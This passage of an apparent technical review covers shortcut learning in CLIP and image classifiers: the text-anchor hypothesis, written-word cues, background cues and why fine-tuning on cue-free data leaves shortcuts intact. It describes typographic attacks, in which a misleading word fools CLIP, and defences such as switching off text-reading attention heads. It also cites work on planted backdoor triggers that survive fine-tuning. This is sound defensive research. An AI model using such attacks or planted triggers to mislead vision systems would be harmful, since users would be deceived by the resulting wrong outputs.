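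For VSE++, latent target decoding recovered two-thirds of the loss on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO, while implicit feature modification recovered nothing. A likely reason is that the encoders can still solve the harder matching task with the unique numbers by representing them more strongly. Unlike a model trained from scratch, CLIP already had content features it could use instead. Reconstructing the caption, as latent target decoding does, directly requires content information, however easy the numbers make the matching.

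The cue in these experiments was extreme because the numbers were easy to read, present on every image-caption pair and, in the main condition, unique to each image. Few natural cues identify a single photograph, so the near-total collapse of VSE++ is better evidence that the loss permits this shortcut than that a similar collapse would happen on ordinary data.

### Does text protect against a cue it does not mention?

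Bleeker and colleagues' models ignored numbers that appeared only on the images, which seems to support the more hopeful view that the caption acts as a fixed anchor. On this view, the encoder has no reason to represent a cue that the caption doesn't mention, and doing so would pull the image's vector away from its caption. Mateos Salles (2026) develops this text-anchor hypothesis and tests it on CLIP in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an honours thesis at Brown University.

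The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Mateos Salles added a patch to images of one, five or all ten classes, using a different patch for each class, and varied the share of those classes' training images that received it. One approach was to put a classifier on CLIP's image encoder and train it with labels, either as a linear probe or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The other was to fine-tune the whole CLIP model with LoRA on the contrastive loss, using captions of the form "An image of a" followed by the class name.

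His measure is accuracy on test images with aligned patches minus accuracy on clean ones. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the encoder under a classifier. The LoRA figures are ranges over four sizes of correction.

| Classes with patches | LoRA, 75% of images patched | Linear probe, 75% | LoRA, 100% patched | Linear probe, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3–0.4 | 0.5 | 9.9–10.0 | 3.8 |
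| Five | 2.6–3.3 | 3.4 | 49.9–50.0 | 27.9 |
| Ten | 2.9–4.0 | 4.4 | 77.2–89.4 | 16.7 |

When every training image in the affected classes carried the patch, the LoRA-trained classifier almost always failed on images from those classes without it. Each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the gaps of 10 points with one class patched and 50 points with five are what one would expect if the classifier got every patched image right and every clean image from those classes wrong. With all ten classes patched, the gap of 89 points means that accuracy on clean images was at most 11%, about the same as guessing. Leaving a quarter of the images unpatched prevented this collapse.

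With contrastive fine-tuning, however, the gap was usually below a tenth of a percentage point, even when every image in the affected class had a patch. Replacing the patch with a checkerboard pattern had no greater effect. Mateos Salles attributes this to the contrastive loss, which he calls a shield against shortcuts.

The contrastive loss alone does not explain why one model collapsed and the other did not. Mateos Salles models the patch as a fixed shift of the image's vector and argues that the loss penalises any movement away from the caption. But training can change the direction of that shift, and a shift towards the right caption lowers the loss. Also, when the captions contain only class names, matching an image to its caption is close to ordinary classification, with the caption vectors serving as the class weights.

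A difference in starting points could explain it. Contrastive fine-tuning began with image and caption vectors that pretraining had already aligned, so the model could already match images to the right class names by their content, and the patch had little to add. The linear probe, and presumably the LoRA classifier, had to learn class weights from scratch on training images where the patch predicted the class as well as the object did and was probably easier to learn. Training a classifier that starts from the caption vectors would distinguish between the two explanations. Palepu and Beam's comparison of CLIP with a supervised network has a similar flaw, because only one of the networks received a new head.

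The accuracy gap can also understate how much a model relies on the patch, because an aligned patch can raise accuracy only on images that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model classifies 96% of clean images correctly, the gap cannot exceed four points, even if the model follows the patch every time one appears. The gaps of about four points at 75% could therefore reflect heavy reliance, and a gap near zero after contrastive fine-tuning does not rule it out.

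A reversed-cue test of CLIP would settle the matter, but the thesis doesn't include one. It does include one for language models. Mateos Salles fine-tuned a model on film reviews in which a single date marked one class, then added that date to all 25,000 test reviews. The model assigned 24,686 of them to that class.

One of his CLIP conditions hints that the model relied on the patch. The largest patch was 100% of the size of the image. An opaque patch of that size would hide the object, so a model that ignored patches should have done much worse on those images. If accuracy stayed the same, the model had probably learned to use the patch as a cue. But the patch may have been transparent or smaller than the description implies, so this is more a question about the experiment than a finding.

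The thesis shows that CLIP kept its accuracy on clean images through contrastive fine-tuning on fully patched classes, while the same encoder with a new classifier lost that accuracy. Mateos Salles notes that this result comes from only one version of CLIP and one dataset of small images.

The results of Bleeker and colleagues and of Mateos Salles conflict less than their conclusions do. Bleeker and colleagues added numbers to both the image and the caption that identified individual pairs, so learning them removed nearly all of the loss. Mateos Salles added patches only to the images, and these identified a class that CLIP could already recognise. Bleeker and colleagues also tested numbers on the images alone, but those numbers were unrelated to anything in the captions. That test shows that an encoder ignores a useless cue, but it is little evidence of how an encoder treats a cue that predicts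 the text without appearing in it.

Palepu and Beam's letters were such a cue, and they are evidence against the strict form of the text-anchor hypothesis. The image and text encoders in that study had not been trained together before the letters were introduced, which fits the idea that the starting point matters. No experiment has yet varied the starting point and the cue's relation to the text separately, so their relative importance is unclear.

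### Written words

Written words are a shared cue that occurs naturally in CLIP's training data. Photographs on the web contain shop signs, book covers and product labels, and captions often repeat the words on them, so reading those words is a good way to match image and caption. Reading them becomes a shortcut when someone uses CLIP to classify the object in a picture and the word in the picture names something else.

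This is the basis of the *typographic attack*, in which the attacker adds a misleading word to the image. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2021. In their best-known example, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because it had a paper label reading "iPod". The attack is a reversed-cue test with a written word as the cue. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) contrasts it with imperceptible perturbations because it exploits the encoder's skill at recognising text. The paper also notes that larger systems such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL use CLIP encoders for vision, and reports that interventions on the encoder also improved answers to questions about attacked images.

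Researchers have traced the effect to particular parts of the encoder. The usual CLIP image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between them through units called attention heads. A summary token collects the information that becomes the image's vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found heads in the second half of the network that pick up written words and pass them to this token. Switching off some of these heads improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading words and reduced it by less than 1% on the ordinary version.

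Hufe and colleagues changed only the heads, so the improvement is evidence that these heads help cause the errors. Attribution maps like those in the watermark experiment cannot provide such evidence. The small loss on ordinary images also suggests that CLIP hardly needs to read to recognise common objects. For a task such as identifying a medicine from its packet, the words are core features, and switching off the heads would do more harm than good.

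Earlier defences mostly relied on extra training, and *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists three. Materzyńska and colleagues learned a transformation of CLIP's output. PAINT fine-tunes the model on synthetic images of attacks, then averages the new weights with the old. Defense-Prefix leaves the model unchanged and puts a learned token before the class name in the text. Dyslexify needs no fine-tuning, and Hufe and colleagues describe it as competitive with the best defences that need it.

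*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tries to reduce the harm to ordinary vision. It finds the relevant heads without labelled examples and shifts their attention away from the image patches instead of switching them off. It also adapts the choice of heads at test time, which reportedly preserves more performance for the same robustness. The paper attributes the problem to the contrastive objective, arguing that it teaches one encoder both to recognize objects and to read text and leaves the two abilities entangled. If so, text supervision makes the encoder more vulnerable when the cue is itself a word.

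### Backgrounds

Backgrounds fall between the two kinds of cue. Some captions mention the snow around a polar bear, so the encoder is supposed to match the snow to the text. Others mention only the bear, and the snow is just something that often appears with it. In both cases, the loss rewards the encoder for associating snow with the words "polar bear".

The clearest evidence that CLIP learned such associations from the web comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on it. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Changing the background from water to land therefore made CLIP less likely to call a bird a waterbird, by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds.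 The same birds were pasted onto both backgrounds, so the difference cannot be due to some birds being harder to recognise.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, wanted a test with real photographs because pasted birds are artificial. They also suspected that earlier tests overstated CLIP's robustness, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. Their benchmark, CounterAnimal, groups photographs of each animal by background. For each animal, it keeps a *common* group with a typical background and a *counter* group with an unusual but plausible one, chosen because a CLIP model's accuracy dropped sharply from the common group to the counter group.

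Wang and colleagues found the drop in CLIP models with different architectures and training data, but little of it in ImageNet models. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the CLIP objective itself adds no robustness. The 2023 model discussed in the previous section doesn't support so strong a claim, because detailed captions do help in that model.

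The comparison with ImageNet models is tilted against CLIP because Wang and colleagues chose pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. The benchmark therefore favours models with different weaknesses, just as the older tests had favoured CLIP. The results show that ImageNet models are more robust to shifts selected for harming CLIP, which is a narrower finding than the statement on the project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP.

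A more basic objection is that the drop may have little to do with backgrounds. The two groups contain different photographs, and the animals in the counter group may be smaller, partly hidden or in odd poses.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a fall in accuracy does not by itself show reliance on the background. It uses a method to estimate how much each cluster of image regions contributes to a prediction. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easier group and 46.6% in the harder one, but the method attributed nearly the same proportion, around 6%, to the background in both groups. Much of the remaining error may come from confusion between similar species. The estimate depends on the method being accurate, and the heatmaps in the chest X-ray experiment missed a strong shortcut.

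These objections weaken CounterAnimal as a measure of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, but the Waterbirds result, which holds the bird constant, still shows a clear effect of background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence. Isolating the object before classifying it improved accuracy on every dataset tested, including CounterAnimal, and brought it close to 100% on Waterbirds. These scores are inflated, though, because the researchers could use the correct label to help choose the best region, and that label isn't available in practice.

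Later papers have not always taken up the criticism. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses CounterAnimal to test methods for steering image vectors, presents the drop as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) instead uses the photographs to teach a shortcut on purpose. In its training data, one species always appears on one background, such as snow, and a similar species always appears on another, such as grass. The classifier is then tested on photographs that reverse this pairing and on a held-out fifth of the photographs that keep it. This tests reliance on the background more directly than comparing two groups of photographs that may differ in difficulty. However, it measures what a classifier learns from the new training data, and a model that followed only the background would still classify the held-out fifth correctly.

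## Why training on images without the cue leaves the shortcut unchanged

Further training on X-rays without letters left the shortcut in Palepu and Beam's supervised network almost intact, with an AUC of only 0.012 when the cue was reversed. The simplest model in which this can happen is a linear classifier, where training on images without the cue cannot change the weight on the cue. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier to motivate a series of experiments on image networks. Shortcuts are not guaranteed to survive such training in deep networks, but they often do.

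### The linear case

Let $x$ be the vector of an image's features, $w$ the classifier's weights and $y$ the label, which is 1 or 0. The classifier gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the logistic loss for one image is

$$
\nabla_w \ell=\big(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y\big)\,x
$$

The bracket is a single number, the error in the predicted probability, so the gradient is a multiple of $x$. Each training step subtracts a multiple of such gradients, so the weights always equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of training images. Every update therefore lies in the *span* of the training images. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all of them ($u\cdot x=0$ for every training image), training does not change $u\cdot w$.

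Suppose an image has only two features: a core feature, which is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for the others, and a cue, which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A classifier with a strong shortcut has weights $w=(1,3)$. The clean images are $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(-1,0)$ with label 0. Their errors are $\sigma(1)-1=-0.269$ and $\sigma(-1)-0=0.269$, and both images give the gradient $(-0.269,\,0)$. One step at a learning rate of 1 raises the core weight from 1 to 1.269 and leaves the cue weight at 3.

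In a reversed-cue test, the healthy patient's image contains the cue, so it is $(-1,1)$. Its score before further training is $-1+3=2$, which gives the disease a probability of 0.88. Clean training can eventually correct this answer, because the core weight keeps growing and the score turns negative once that weight passes 3. But the growth slows as the errors on clean images shrink. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the core weight is only 1.02 after 7,000 steps and takes about 1.9 million steps to reach 3. Even after the answer is corrected, the cue weight is still 3, so a patient with weaker signs of health would still get the wrong diagnosis.

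A real cue is rarely orthogonal to every clean image. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, state a known result that covers partial overlap. For linear regression with more features than images, trained until the error on the new data is zero, the final weights are

$$
\gamma=P_\perp\theta_S+P_\parallel\theta_T
$$

where $\theta_S$ are the weights from the original training, $\theta_T$ are the correct weights for the new task, $P_\parallel$ projects onto the span of the new images and $P_\perp$ projects onto everything orthogonal to it. The model learns the new task inside the span and keeps its old weights outside. If part of the cue's direction lies inside, training corrects that part of the response. More time does not correct the rest, since the formula already describes training that has run to completion.

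A small dataset spans only a small part of the input space. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on 970 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image has 150,528 values, so together they span at most 970 of 150,528 dimensions. A linear model trained further on those pixels would keep its old weights in more than 99% of directions.

### Weight decay is usually too slow

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the training data affect it. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that weight decay suppresses irrelevant components of a linear network's weight vector, because it favours the smallest vector that solves the task. The weight on a cue that never appears in the data is irrelevant in this sense, so it should eventually shrink to zero.

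The difficulty is the time this takes. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, a weight that gets no gradient from the data shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. After $T$ steps,

$$
w_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T w_0\approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}w_0
$$

For example, with a learning rate of $\eta=0.00001$, a decay of $\lambda=0.01$ and $T=7{,}000$ steps, the exponent is −0.0007, so the cue weight keeps about 99.9% of its size, falling from 3 to 2.998. Halving it would take about 6.9 million steps. The learning rate and the number of steps match Palepu and Beam's further training, if each batch held 32 images, but the decay is an assumption.

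The formula holds for plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient, so a decay term that passes through this rescaling can shrink an idle weight much faster. A larger learning rate or decay also speeds up the shrinkage. Salman and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.05 and a decay of 0.01 for an experiment on celebrity faces. Allowing for their use of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, that run would shrink an idle weight in a linear model by very roughly 40%. The settings for their 970 images would shrink it by less than 0.1%.

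### Shared weights in deep networks

A version of the span rule applies to each layer of a deep network. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) explains that the gradient for a fully connected layer lies in the span of that layer's inputs. After the first layer, those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, which can change during training. So the rule preserves a shortcut only to the extent that clean images never produce activity in the directions that carry the cue.

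In a convolutional network, clean images usually leave no such direction at the first layer. Each first-layer filter in a ResNet covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, and a single photograph contains thousands of different patches. The filters that respond to the edges of a stamped letter also respond to other edges, so training on clean images changes the network's response to letters as well. Cue-free training can therefore weaken a shortcut in a deep network, even though it cannot change the cue weight in a linear one.

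The same overlap can also strengthen the shortcut. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a linear encoder and a linear head are trained together, the head changes but the encoder's features never change along directions orthogonal to the training data. For example, the classifier $(1,3)$ can be split into an encoder that outputs the single feature $h=x_1+3x_2$ and a head that multiplies $h$ by 1. On the clean images from the earlier example, the head's weight and the encoder's core weight start equal and get equal gradients, so they rise together, while the encoder's cue weight stays at 3. When both rising weights reach 1.5, the response to the core feature has risen from 1 to 2.25, and the response to the cue has risen from 3 to 4.5. The score of the healthy patient with the cue is now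 2.25 instead of 2, so the classifier is more confident in the wrong diagnosis. The core feature has gained relative to the cue, but the score becomes correct only after both rising weights pass 3.

Kumar and colleagues studied the loss of good features rather than the survival of bad ones. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar kinds of images and 59% on unfamiliar kinds, while a linear probe averaged 83% and 66%. Their measurements in deep networks also showed that fine-tuning changed features more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. This supports applying the linear argument to deep networks as an approximation, although unfamiliar images differ from the training data in far more ways than one added cue.

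The approximation should be most accurate when separate neurons detect the cue. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, and a unit that outputs zero on an image gets no gradient from it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing planted triggers, says ordinary fine-tuning fails because the neurons that detect the trigger are inactive on clean images and so get gradients close to zero. *BAN* (2024) also attributes the failure to the trigger not being activated by clean data. This explanation is less convincing for a natural cue such as a background, because the neurons that detect it probably respond to many ordinary images too.

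### Low loss on clean images

When a network already classifies images without the cue well, further training on them changes its weights little, including the weights that cue and content share. This is because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks with the error, as the contrastive gradient does. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) uses this effect to explain why networks fail to learn some features. During further training, the same effect can preserve a shortcut that the network has already learned.

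Low loss probably does not fully explain the result for Palepu and Beam's supervised network. Its AUC on unmarked X-rays fell, so further training did change its weights. The first round of training had also led it to associate the absence of letters with health, so its disease scores may have been too low on the clean images. Further training could correct that error by adding a constant to the network's score for each finding, without changing its response to the letters. This would not affect the AUC, because adding the same amount to every patient's score does not change their ranking.

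### Experiments with cue-free data

Salman and colleagues use the term *bias transfer* for a shortcut that survives in a new task. They taught a network a shortcut or identified one it already had, adapted the network to new data, and then added the cue to test images. They compared training a new head on a frozen encoder with full fine-tuning. They plot most results without giving the values, but the direction of each is clear.

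| Cue | Data for further training | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Shortcut remains | Remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares placed regardless of class | Partly remains | Removed |
| People beside dogs | No people | Remains | Remains |
| Gender as a cue for age | Women only | Remains | Remains |
| Gender as a cue for age | Men and women, balanced by age | Remains | Remains |
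| Tennis balls and fences | CIFAR-10 | Remains | Remains |

For the yellow square, they trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on ImageNet. They added the square to a fraction of the dog photographs, which cover 118 of the 1,000 classes, and left the labels unchanged. They then adapted the network to other datasets that had no squares. Their list of datasets runs from 2,040 training images of flowers to 75,750 of food. Their measure was the *attack success rate*,

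$$
\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\big[C(T(x))\neq y \,\big|\, C(x)=y\big]
$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $T$ adds the square to image $x$, and $y$ is the true label. It is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong once they carry the square.

Any wrong answer counts toward the rate, so a square that hides part of an object also raises it. To allow for this, Salman and colleagues ran the same test on networks whose ImageNet training images had no squares. The networks that had seen squares did consistently worse. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. Putting squares on more of the dogs made the original network more sensitive to squares but had no clear effect on the adapted networks.

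The result for full fine-tuning depends on the network, though. When Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, all of them seemed more resistant to the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning. With a frozen encoder, the shortcut carried over in every architecture. The evidence that the shortcut persists is therefore much broader when the encoder is frozen than when it is fully fine-tuned.

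The experiment on dogs and people is closer to Palepu and Beam's, because the task stayed the same and only the cue was removed from the data. Salman and colleagues selected photographs from MS-COCO in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats, and trained a network to tell the two animals apart. They then trained it further on 485 dogs and 485 cats with no people in the picture. Even after full fine-tuning, the network was highly sensitive to people. A comparison network trained without images of people was also slightly sensitive to them before further training. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the photographs caused this.

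Salman and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. Pasting a yellow circle on an ImageNet photograph makes a standard network more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a chain-link pattern does the same for "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 contains neither class, but after they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10, adding either pattern to the test images still skewed its predictions heavily towards particular classes. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

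This makes it plausible that ordinary pretraining passes on shortcuts, but the comparison is less controlled than the one for the yellow square. A network pretrained on ImageNet differs from one trained only on CIFAR-10 in everything it learned from ImageNet, of which the tennis balls are a small part. A network pretrained on ImageNet without tennis balls would be a better comparison.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, tested full fine-tuning on clean images as a baseline for their own method, and got mixed results. One network, which classified photographs of skin lesions, had learned to associate coloured patches with one class, where they appeared in 1.5% of the training images. After they retrained every layer on 700 clean images per class, accuracy on clean test images improved, but accuracy on images with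 an added patch barely changed. They conclude that leaving a feature out of a limited sample is not enough to remove it from the model.

Retraining on images without the cue largely worked for handwritten digits. The cue was a three-pixel mark in the corner of 70% of the eights. The original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when the mark was added to every test digit. After retraining on clean digits, accuracy on marked digits was within 4% of the original network's accuracy on unmarked ones. This retraining needed more than 200 images per digit to reach 90% accuracy on marked digits, whereas the other methods needed 25. Training without the cue also did well on one of four tasks with ImageNet photographs, telling cartons from envelopes when the cue was a watermark and web address.

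Linhardt and colleagues retrained only on images that the original network already classified correctly, so training had little error to correct. Retraining on harder clean images might change the network more, for better or worse.

### A cue that appears with both labels

Salman and colleagues also placed the yellow square on random images in the new dataset, regardless of class, which made the data cue-balanced instead of cue-free. With full fine-tuning, the network lost its sensitivity to the square, but with a frozen encoder, some sensitivity remained.

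The linear example shows why the square's presence helps. We start again with $w=(1,3)$ and put the cue on one image of each class, $(1,1)$ with label 1 and $(-1,1)$ with label 0. The first image has a score of 4 and a probability of 0.982, so its error is −0.018. The second has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.881, so its error is 0.881. Because the cue feature is 1 in both images, these errors are also the gradients for the cue weight. The first gradient raises the weight slightly, while the second lowers it by 49 times as much. One step at a learning rate of 1, averaged over the two images, lowers the cue weight from 3 to 2.57 and raises the core weight from 1 to 1.45. The two gradients for the cue weight cancel only when that weight reaches zero.

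Cue-balanced data produces a gradient that lowers the cue weight, but how far the weight falls depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. In this example, 7,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would lower it only to 2.97.

With a frozen encoder, training may be unable to make the correction at all. An encoder with the single output $h=x_1+3x_2$ gives 4 for a patient with the disease and the cue, 2 for a healthy patient with the cue, 1 for a patient with the disease and no cue, and −1 for a healthy patient with no cue. No threshold on $h$ separates the patients with the disease (4 and 1) from the healthy ones (2 and −1). Full fine-tuning can lower the encoder's weight on the cue to zero, after which $h$ is 1 for everyone with the disease and −1 for everyone else. A ResNet-18 encoder has 512 outputs, which give a new head more ways to work around the cue. This fits the partial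 improvement that Salman and colleagues found.

### When balanced data did not remove the bias

The experiment on faces complicates the contrast. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Men made up 80% of the old faces and 20% of the young ones. They then trained the network further on 10,000 other photographs, in which men made up 0%, 20% or 50% of each age group.

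In all three cases, even after full fine-tuning, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one originally trained on balanced data. The set containing only women could hardly have corrected the link between gender and age, since gender did not vary in it. But in the other two sets, gender varied and was independent of age, just as the yellow square was independent of class.

Gender may be harder to remove because it affects many of the same facial features as age, whereas a yellow square is easy to separate from the rest of a picture. Training was also short, at about 200 steps (20 epochs on 10,000 images in batches of 1,024). Either explanation would fit the results, so cue-balanced data is better described as allowing a correction than ensuring one.

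Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to recognise gender in CelebA and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each on 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images, and compared how often each network wrongly detected an attribute in women and in men. The network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the most biased of the other three on seven attributes, but it was more biased on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

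More data removed this difference. The network pretrained on gender matched its comparison network after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Inherited bias was stronger when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the new data, and when it was harder to see than gender.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because Salman's team froze layers. That explains only part of the disagreement, because Salman and colleagues also found that shortcuts survived full fine-tuning. A more important difference is that Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on images of both men and women, with and without each attribute. Errors during training could therefore expose their networks' reliance on gender, which cannot happen when the images lack the cue. Their results are good evidence that enough varied data can overwrite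 a shortcut, but they did not test whether data without the cue can.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP models with more social bias before adaptation did not consistently have more afterwards. They connected 29 pretrained CLIP models to frozen language models, trained them to answer questions about images or write captions, and compared bias before and after across 28 combinations of bias measure, task and attribute, such as gender or skin tone. The adapted models' internal representations also became more alike, which Ramos and colleagues offer as an explanation.

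This is a reason not to assume that Salman and colleagues' results apply to every use of CLIP. But it is weak evidence that further training removes shortcuts, because the measures of bias were unstable. For example, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the full set of photographs had the highest on photographs with guitars. We also cannot tell from a correlation across models whether any one of them lost a shortcut, since they could all keep much of their bias while their ranking changed.

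## How fine-tuning stays close to the shortcut solution

Training on images without the cue puts little pressure on a network to stop using a shortcut. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image classifiers on such images and compared the weights before and after. At small and medium learning rates, loss usually stayed low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the cue. At a large learning rate, loss no longer stayed low along that line and the network stopped relying on the cue, but when the clean dataset was small, it also lost most of the benefit of its earlier training.

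### Straight and curved paths between solutions

A network's weights together define a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. The *loss landscape* gives the loss at every point for a particular dataset, and training moves the weights downhill to a point where the loss is low. Large networks have many such low-loss solutions. If the training set contains a reliable cue, some solutions use the core features and others use the cue.

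Two solutions are *mode connected* if a continuous path joins them without a rise in loss along the way. If the straight line between them is such a path, they have *linear mode connectivity*. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, give the usual measure of how far a line falls short of this, the barrier height:

$$
\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\Big]
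$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ is the position on the line. The formula finds the point where the loss most exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

A loss barrier can appear between two networks that compute the same function. For example, the network $f(x)=\max(0,ax)+\max(0,bx)$ computes the absolute value of $x$ both when $(a,b)=(1,-1)$ and when $(a,b)=(-1,1)$. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0 and the squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 rises from 0 to 1. Swapping the two units of one network makes its weights identical to the other's and removes the barrier.

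Researchers therefore try to reorder the units of one network to match the other before calling the two disconnected. An exact search for the best order is impractical for large networks. Lubana and colleagues used a greedy method that matches one layer at a time, so a remaining barrier could mean the method missed a better order.

In one experiment, one ResNet-18 was trained on images with cues and another on images without them. No straight path of low loss joined the two networks, even after their units were reordered, but a curved one was easy to find. The response to the cue changed along the curve, so a low-loss path connects a shortcut solution to one without the shortcut. Because the loss is low all along this path, it does little to push fine-tuning from one end to the other. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) proposes another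 obstacle. It finds that the curvature of the loss landscape can vary along a path even where the loss hardly changes, and argues that this confines noisy training to one region.

### Mechanistic similarity

Lubana and colleagues call a network *invariant* to a change in its input if the change does not raise its average loss. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same set of changes. A network that classifies only by a coloured box in the image is invariant to replacing the object, while one that classifies only by the object is invariant to moving the box, so the two are dissimilar.

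The definition is all-or-nothing. A network that follows the cue on 90% of images and one that follows it on 5% both lack invariance to it, so they can count as similar. The CLIP encoder in the watermark study recovered only partly, so by this definition its mechanism may not have changed. The experiments below instead measure accuracy on altered images, which shows how strongly a network relies on the cue.

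### The conjecture and the theorem

The conjecture is that two networks with the same invariances can always be linearly connected, after allowing for symmetries such as the order of their units, and so two solutions that cannot be connected this way must be mechanistically dissimilar.

The argument about fine-tuning depends on the converse, that linearly connected networks have the same invariances. This does not follow from the conjecture and is false for linear models. Suppose a core feature $x_1$ and a cue $x_2$ both equal the label in every training example. The weights $(1,0)$ use only the core feature, $(0,1)$ use only the cue, and every point on the line between them, such as $(0.5,0.5)$, also fits the data perfectly. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

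Their theorem addresses the converse only in a narrow setting. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is the average of those units, and data in which several features predict the label perfectly. The features differ in complexity, roughly the number of cuts needed to sort a feature's values into the two classes. In this setting, if one network relies on a simple feature and another on a more complex one, no reordering of units gives a straight path of zero loss between them.

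This is because a ReLU unit's output bends upwards at any point along the line where the unit switches on or off for some input. On a zero-loss path the average output must stay constant, so no unit's output can bend, because no other unit's output bends downwards to offset it. Each unit must therefore respond to the same inputs at both ends. Lubana and colleagues then argue that units that detect a complex feature respond to a different share of the inputs than units that detect a simple one.

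Both steps limit how far the theorem applies to real networks. Most real networks have both positive and negative output weights, so upward and downward bends could cancel. The second step assumes that a unit responds to a fraction $1/(2K)$ of the inputs, where $K$ is the complexity. This fraction is undefined at $K=0$, the simplest case and one that the paper uses in its own test. In that test, with 512 hidden units and 50,000 synthetic inputs, networks could be linearly connected when they relied on the same feature but not when they relied on different ones.

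For deep networks, both the conjecture and its converse rest on experiments, but later papers overstate the evidence for the conjecture. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes it as proved, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) writes that research has "demonstrated" it. The original paper's abstract also uses the word "demonstrate", which encourages this reading.

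Juneja and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They compared classifiers that were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some used a shortcut based on shared words, and would accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". The barrier on the line between two classifiers was low if both used the shortcut or both avoided it, and high if only one used it. The two groups also differed in ordinary test performance, so the barriers may not reflect the shortcut alone.

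On a different task, recognising duplicate questions, some shortcut classifiers near the boundary between the groups drifted towards the better group during training, while those far from the boundary became more entrenched. All this training used the original data, so the result shows that more of the same training may not help, but it doesn't show whether training on clean data would.

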